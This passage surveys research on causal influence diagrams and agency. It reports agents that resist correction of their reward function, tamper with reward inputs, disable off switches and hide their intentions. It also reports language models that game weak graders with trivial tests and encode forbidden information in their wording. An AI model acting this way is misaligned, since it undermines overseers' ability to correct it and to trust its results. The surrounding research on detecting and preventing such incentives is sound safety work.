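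Their example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two other squares, one that switches the reward for rocks between −1 and +1 and one that does the same for diamonds. An ordinary reward maximiser sets both rewards to +1 and collects all the rocks and diamonds. In the diagram, a path runs from the agent's action through the later reward function to the agent's reward.

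Everitt and colleagues analyse four designs that other researchers had proposed:

| Design | Behaviour on the grid | Remaining reason to influence the reward function or feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the future by its current reward function, and plans for later changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks | To keep the function as it is |
| Judges the future by its current reward function, and ignores later changes | Doesn't avoid the user or touch the switches, and collects diamonds | None |
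| Tries to satisfy the user's real preferences, which it infers from feedback | Visits the user at once if it knows the feedback is trustworthy, then collects diamonds | To make the feedback more informative |
| Uses the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed safe policy | Works out that the user would have corrected the function, and collects diamonds | To make the actual function more informative about that one |

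The first two designs qualify Demski and Garrabrant's view of Dewey's proposal. Scoring plans by current values does remove the agent's reason to seize the reward button, but if the agent foresees that its values may change, it has a new reason to stop anyone from correcting them. In the second design, the agent avoids this by planning as if it will keep its current reward function, even when it won't. This makes the agent easy to correct, but it also means the agent won't protect a good reward function from accidents.

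For both designs, these results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that rewards depend on the state of the world rather than on later versions of the function. For the agent that plans for changes, they also assume that the function carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might tamper with the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

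The assumption about effects on the world fails if people can read the agent's code, as the interviewer could in Demski and Garrabrant's security-guard example. The agent might then rewrite its goals to look trustworthy.

An agent that learns the user's real preferences relies on the designer to specify how feedback relates to those preferences, and it can't check this specification because it never observes the true reward. If the specification is wrong, the agent may ignore a valid correction. It might also interrogate the user forcefully to learn more. An agent with the safe-policy design doesn't need this specification, but it can ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy.

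The agent can also tamper with the inputs to its reward function. In another version of the grid, it can tape pictures of diamonds over its camera lens. A reward function that takes the agent's whole history as input could in principle reward only honest behaviour, provided some fixed policy reliably does the task. But designers who already knew that policy could program it directly.

Bill Hibbard more practically proposes basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that knows it taped a picture to its lens still believes the diamond isn't there. If it also ignores future changes to its predictive model, it has no incentive to corrupt that model. This approach assumes that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. It also requires a fixed reward function that reads the agent's beliefs correctly, and observations that sometimes reveal whether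 the task is done.

*Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, says that these designs arose independently of formal causal analysis and that all of them turn out to work by cutting causal links. The diagrams' contribution was to expose the assumptions, which the reward-tampering paper describes as easy to miss without careful causal modelling.

They also capture only part of Emmy's situation. The reward function is inside the world, but the process that chooses actions is not, and the analysis assumes clearly defined actions and observations. The agent can change what it gets rewarded for, but unlike in Orseau and Ring's framework, a collision can't erase half its memory.

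### What the method is for

Researchers can use the diagrams to find bad incentives in a training setup before working out the details of training. In one study described in the progress report, researchers used them to predict how different learning algorithms would respond to a user who can interrupt them. The diagrams implied that evolutionary search, which keeps whatever scores best, would learn both to disable the off switch and to hide its intentions. Q-learning, which updates as if its next action will be the best one, would do neither. A version of the SARSA algorithm that learns from the actions actually carried out would disable the switch without hiding anything. In this case the diagrams yielded new predictions, which experiments in small grid worlds confirmed.

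Researchers also use the diagrams to compare safety proposals in one notation. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew diagrams of most of the prominent proposals of the time. In two of them, reward modelling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an agent learns what a person wants. In reward modelling, the person's feedback trains a model that produces the rewards. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person acts in the same world as the agent, and the rewards come directly from the person's preferences, so the agent may never find out how well it did.

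The same paper covers a system that predicts share prices and is rewarded for accuracy. If traders trust the system, it can bankrupt a company by predicting that the company will be worthless. A "counterfactual oracle" avoids this by scoring the prediction in a hypothetical world where nobody reads it. Its diagram has no path from the prediction through the real world to the reward.

Everitt and colleagues treat a system as an agent whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well. They acknowledge that this works poorly for systems with limited reasoning, and for systems that become less goal-directed through self-modification or accidental damage. Both kinds of system are central to MIRI's work on embedded agency.

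The group's later aims are broader. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues want a theory of agency that explains how agents arise, how to recognise them and how people lose their own agency. They hope it will help designers avoid risky systems and help regulators decide what counts as evidence of safety.

Everitt has also suggested that agent foundations research turn from artificial agency towards human agency. Researchers have studied self-modification in artificial agents for years, and Everitt sees changes in a person's values as another case of self-modification. The change in the user whom the recommender makes angry is a small example.

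### Christiano's doubts and Carey's reply

Paul Christiano, who helped devise reflective oracles, thought it was a good idea to apply this kind of analysis to deployed reinforcement-learning systems, partly because it makes researchers think through the questions formally. But he expected that most systems people want to deploy would have some problematic control incentive, so the analysis couldn't be used to screen them. He thought developers would need to know in detail how their system responds to its incentives, and he was less sure they would need a general framework for that.

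Christiano also thought the method missed important incentives. If agent A predicts the world and agent B optimises A's predictions about B's own actions, the two together have an incentive to manipulate the world, but the formalism doesn't easily show this. Overall, Christiano probably valued agent foundations work such as logical induction, a MIRI theory of reasoning under mathematical uncertainty, more than the causal agenda.

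Ryan Carey accepted most of these points, including that nobody could remove control incentives from every variable, but was more hopeful. The goal was to take particular variables, such as an off switch or a person's values, and prove either how to remove the incentive or that removing it is impossible under realistic assumptions. An impossibility proof would be useful because it would justify putting resources into other approaches. Carey also conceded that the group had done little on safety in the previous year, partly because the projects had to fit into its members' PhDs.

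This answers the objection about filtering, since the fix to the recommender targets a single variable and is useful even if other incentives remain. The answer to the two-agent case was weaker. Carey was confident that diagrams with several agents would handle it, but Everitt, Fox and colleagues later listed that extension as future work. By then they had a complete test for value of information across several decisions, but it applied only to a single agent that remembers enough of its past. They also noted that the existing test misses an incentive in actor-critic systems, in which one component chooses actions and another scores them.

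### Use inside DeepMind

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) contains the clearest use of the diagrams in work on language models. It addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes an early action that makes it easier to earn undeserved reward later. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA uses only the immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look good to the overseer in advance.

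In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and scored well while writing bad code. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code.

In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to encode nationality in its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant as needing "careful consideration". MONA's decisions did not depend on nationality, and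 it performed about as well as possible without that information.

Farquhar and colleagues use CIDs to prove that a MONA agent has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has one on all of them. The proof is a few lines long. Such an incentive requires a path from the agent's decision through the variable to a utility node, and in MONA's diagram later rewards are not utility nodes and do not lead to any.

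This mostly restates the training rule, which already excludes later rewards. The experiments don't depend on the diagram, and the theorem doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because an agent could still find the first step of a hack by chance if that step earned an immediate reward. The agent also still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer.

The diagram has no arrow from later outcomes to the overseer's approval, and this assumption matters. When the researchers instead based approval on how a frozen copy of the model would finish the task, the loan model went back to encoding nationality.

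The diagrams mainly illustrate the idea in MONA, but earlier causal work helped lead to it. Farquhar and colleagues say that causal analysis of reward hacking led to decoupled approval, an earlier method that resembles theirs. They also describe the fix for the recommender as a special case of MONA. They credit Christiano's 2014 proposal for agents that act on approval as another forerunner, though it didn't come from the diagrams.

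MONA is not evidence of use in products, since Farquhar and colleagues recommended against training the systems of the time with it.

In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024), Shah, Farquhar and Dragan of DeepMind's safety team wrote that the team's causal research "continues to inform" safety methods that manage an agent's incentives, such as those that reward good steps rather than good outcomes. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar list one such method, MONA, under "Amplified Oversight", their work on helping weak overseers train strong AI systems, rather than under causal research. They describe the causal research as a study of agency, including a proof that generally competent agents must learn a model of their world and tests of goal-directedness in language models. They don't mention influence diagrams, and the production safeguards they describe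 rely on other methods, such as monitoring and probes that read a model's internal activity.

Researchers still use the notation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses CIDs to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), which draws on economics and AI, cites the models behind the four incentive tests as part of the work that joined causal modelling to game theory.

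## Discovering Agents: a causal test for agency

An influence diagram is only right if the person drawing it has correctly identified the decisions and utilities, and the incentive tests take those choices as given. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to check those choices by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For instance, a firm that sets prices to maximise profit would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

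The same researchers announced the work in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022) as a way to have more confidence in safety analyses that use influence diagrams.

### The mouse on the ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right ($D$), ends up in one of the outer squares ($X$), and either finds cheese there or doesn't ($U$). The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it meant to with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability

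$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

If the mouse goes left, the probability is 0.30, so it goes right. If someone changes $q$ to 0.1, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change goes left.

Kenton and colleagues pair each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable: the mouse's decision rule ($\tilde D$), the slipperiness of the floor ($\tilde X$) and the usual place of the cheese ($\tilde U$). To change a mechanism, an experimenter alters the floor or moves the cheese for every trial and waits for the mouse to learn. Pushing the mouse to one side in a single trial changes only $X$ and gives the mouse no chance to adapt its rule.

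Algorithm 1 turns such experiments into a mechanised causal graph. For each pair of variables, it varies one while holding all the rest fixed, and draws an arrow from the first to the second if the second changes. Moving the cheese changes the mouse's rule, so there is an arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$. Making the floor so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way ($p = 0.25$) also reverses the best choice, so there is an arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$.

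The mouse responds to both changes, but it cares about its position only because of the cheese. To detect this, the algorithm looks for "terminal" arrows. An arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$ when $W$ no longer affects anything else.
- $\tilde V$ stops responding when $V$ no longer affects anything else.

The arrow from the cheese to the mouse's rule meets both conditions. Finding cheese has no further effects in this model, so there is nothing to cut off. If the mouse's choice no longer affected where it ended up, the mouse would have no reason to adapt to the cheese.

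The arrow from the ice fails the first condition. If the mouse gets cheese half the time wherever it lands, left and right are equally good however icy the floor is, and the mouse stops responding to the ice.

**Algorithm 2** converts the result into a game graph. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. All other variables are chance nodes. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent. The mouse's choice is therefore a decision, the cheese is its utility, and its position is a chance node. (A third algorithm converts game graphs back into mechanised graphs.)

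### Rocks, thermostats and trained policies

A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. It isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

A thermostat is a harder case. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent either. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

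The same goes for most systems trained by reinforcement learning. After training, the policy is frozen and doesn't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, whereas retraining would produce a different policy. The training process is therefore an agent, but the trained policy usually isn't. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. However, a robot already at work in a factory may not count as an agent, even though it is what could hurt someone.

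Language models don't fall clearly on either side of this line. In a series of posts for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues put them at the top of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's scale of adaptive agents, partly because people can teach them things in a prompt. A model with frozen weights adapts without retraining when it changes its plan after reading that a tool now works differently.

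Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Legg had proposed a different formal definition in 2018. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, a system is an agent if assuming that it pursues an objective makes the description of its behaviour shorter. This fails for very simple choices, such as a single choice between left and right, which takes only one bit to record and so can't be shortened. The definition also considers only what a system actually does, so it may classify the rock as an agent.

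Kenton and colleagues say that their definition closely matches Garrabrant's idea that agents are ways for the future to influence the past. The mouse chooses before it slides or finds the cheese, but the arrows between mechanisms run from the ice and the cheese back to its decision rule. The mouse has learned from earlier trials what tends to happen, so no signal has to travel back in time.

### Corrections to earlier incentive analysis

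Kenton and colleagues show that the diagram of the repaired recommender, which is rewarded for the number of predicted clicks, fits two different systems, only one of which is safe.

In the unsafe system, the click model learns from users whom earlier posts have made angry. If angry posts stopped making people angry, the retrained model would predict 3 clicks for the angry feed instead of 7, and the recommender would switch to the calm feed, which gets 4. So the recommender's policy adapts to how posts change people, and Kenton and colleagues take this as a sign that the recommender influences people in a goal-directed way. The mechanised graph shows this adaptation as a chain of arrows, absent from the original diagram, that runs from the way opinions change, through the predicted clicks, to the policy.

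*Discovering Agents* concludes that the incentive tests are reliable only if no mechanism other than the agents' decision rules depends on another mechanism. The unsafe recommender breaks this condition.

The other correction concerns systems in which one agent optimises another's predictions, as the actor does with the critic's in an actor-critic system. Christiano had pointed out that one could reasonably draw a diagram of such a system in which only the critic is an agent and its utility is the accuracy of its predictions. The incentive test then finds no incentive to influence the world or the reward, although the system as a whole is clearly trying to influence both.

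The two algorithms find two agents in this system. The critic's policy adapts directly when actions have different effects, and the actor's policy adapts when the critic's output changes. The existing test covers only one agent, so it now gives no answer instead of the wrong one. Kenton and colleagues get the expected incentive from a coarser diagram that treats the actor and critic as one agent.

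### Assumptions and failures

Kenton and colleagues worked through these examples by reasoning about how each system would respond, and did not run experiments on trained systems. They prove that the algorithms recover the correct game graph under five assumptions:

1. Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
2. Every agent makes the best possible decision in every situation, whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms.
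3. Agents break ties between equally good policies in a fixed order.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms that terminal arrows enter.
5. The experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The proof relies on the fourth assumption to show that the algorithms never mistake anything else for a decision, which is much of what such a test should establish. The second assumption is unrealistic for any actual system. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) treats it as one option among several by stating how agents choose their decision rules and deriving the arrows between mechanisms from that.

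Two examples violate the first assumption. When a robot and a human share a utility, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the algorithms classify them as one agent. The algorithms also fail to detect an agent whose utility depends on someone else's decision but not on its own. Suppose Red's choice affects only Blue's utility, and Blue's choice affects only Red's. Blue's policy may depend on Red's policy, so Red could gain by having a different one. But the algorithms label Red's choice and utility as chance nodes, because the assumptions rule out agents that choose a policy for its effect on another agent's policy.

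MIRI's security-guard example depends on that same route, since the interviewer reads the applicant's policy before deciding whether to hire.

The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. For example, a model could include a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. With all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out only the blueprint, or the utility if the modeller leaves out only the readings.

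In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend this point to agency in general. They argue that an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt to its inputs, and that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice by the observer. For example, an observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C has the goal of doing so. To dismiss that goal as meaningless, the observer needs a further principle, such as that a goal must help to predict something. The argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to future work.

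### A graded measure

Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, who both worked on *Discovering Agents*, later helped to write a critique of it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) objects that nothing in the earlier theory determines what counts as a mechanism. The algorithms find an agent if the cheese's location is treated as a mechanism variable, but not if it is treated as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, although the causal model is essentially the same. The critique adds that the algorithms give only yes-or-no answers, require utilities to be in the model already, and are impractical to run.

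Their alternative, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given utility $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{pa}^D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $\mathrm{pa}^D$ is what it observes, and $|D|$ is the number of options it has. Each $\pi'$ is the most random policy that achieves a given level of expected utility, so the measure also covers agents that pursue a goal badly.

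Suppose the mouse can see the cheese and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction is an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese, which has an average log score of −0.50. A coin flip has a log score of −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. Goal-directedness is 0 for a mouse that moves at random and 0.69, the maximum, for one that always moves towards the cheese. It is also 0.69 for a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the utility.

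MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid world with a cliff. Scores fell as policies became more random and as the goal became easier. When the goal region grew from length one to two, the best policy's score dropped from 37.8 to 21.4 because more policies now did well, which made success weaker evidence of trying.

The measure is easier to compute but lacks the main strength of the earlier definition, because it depends only on how a system behaves in the situations it actually meets. If the cheese is always on the right, a toy mouse that can only turn right gets the full 0.69, just as the compression definition might count the rock as an agent. MacDermott and colleagues suggest also measuring behaviour under interventions, but leave this to future work.

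The choice of variables matters here too, because any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore be uninformative. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a simpler measure, based on whether a policy is close to optimal for many reward functions that each reward only a few outcomes. Xu and Rivera tested it in toy environments.

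Work on language models has been more practical. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as how fully a model uses the capabilities it has, so that a model doesn't score badly just because a task is too hard for it. Most of the models it tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes of a model's internal activity. Irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected the agent's behaviour, but changes to the task that kept its difficulty the same did not. Neither study applies the 2022 algorithms.

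### Decision theories in mechanised graphs

Mechanised graphs have also brought the causal work closer to MIRI's questions about decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein had objected that causal decision theory may not identify the best action because it treats an agent's action as a single node in a graph. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) adds a node for the agent's decision rule, which other parts of the world can depend on.

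In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds \$1,000 and an opaque box holds either \$1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put \$1 million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would leave the \$1,000. In the graph, the prediction depends on your decision rule.

Decision theories differ in how they use this graph. In evidential decision theory, you treat your action as evidence about your rule, and so about whether the million is there, and you take one box. In causal decision theory, you imagine setting your action from outside, which cuts its link to the rule, and you take both boxes. In functional decision theory, which MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares developed, you imagine setting the rule itself, and you take one box.

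In "updateless" theories, an agent chooses a rule without taking account of what it has observed. This matters if both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts \$1 million in the second only if it expects you to take just that box when you see it's full. Once you see the million, taking both boxes gets you \$1,000 more. But people who reason this way average \$11,000, while those who would take only the full box average \$990,010.

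In the twin prisoner's dilemma, you play against an agent with the same source code.

| Decision theory | Expected utility it maximises | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid D, \mathrm{pa}^D]$ | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(D), \mathrm{pa}^D]$ | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
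| Updateless evidential | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \tilde D]$ | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(\tilde D)]$, physical causes | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(\tilde D)]$, logical causes | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The last two rows differ only in what counts as a cause. Under physical causation, changing your rule doesn't change your twin's. In functional decision theory, changing your rule means supposing that the shared code produces a different rule wherever it runs, so your twin's rule changes too.

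MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli call this an epistemic problem, because nobody can say, even in principle, how an agent could discover such logical effects by observation or experiment. They think updateless evidential theory is probably an adequate substitute. The graphs therefore make MIRI's theory precise but don't provide the account of logical counterfactuals it needs.

### World models

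In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what an agent must have learned to be competent. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent observes the state fully and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to $n$ steps, or a choice between such sequences. On every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

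They prove that one can then work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's policy alone. If $P$ is the probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state, the error in the estimate $\hat P$ is at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $n = 51$, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent is optimal and 0.14 if it does half as well as it could. The guarantee is weak for rare events. For $P = 0.001$, the bound is about 0.006 even if the agent is optimal, which is six times the probability.

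The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how often the mouse's steps succeed rather than slide the wrong way. We ask an optimal agent to attempt a step 99 times, and let it choose between the goal that at most $r$ attempts succeed and the goal that more than $r$ do. As we raise $r$ from zero, the agent switches from "more than $r$" to "at most $r$" at about 75, so we can infer that a step succeeds about 75% of the time.

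An agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action does not need such a model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover one from its policy.

They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so broke the theorem's assumption. They hope people could use such models to check the plans of agents that are otherwise hard to interpret. The theorem shows only that an agent's policy contains the information in the model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

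*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and do well only on average. It also covers agents that can't observe everything. One can't generally recover the transition probabilities from these agents, because different hidden states can look the same from outside. But to do well, they must remember enough to distinguish pasts that lead to different futures, at least where their goals depend on the difference.

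Both results keep the dualistic framework, because the environment responds only to the agent's actions. The theorem by Richens and colleagues still suggests that Emmy, who is too small to hold an accurate model of her whole world, can't be reliably good at every long task in it. Neither result addresses how she should reason with a model that leaves out the true world.
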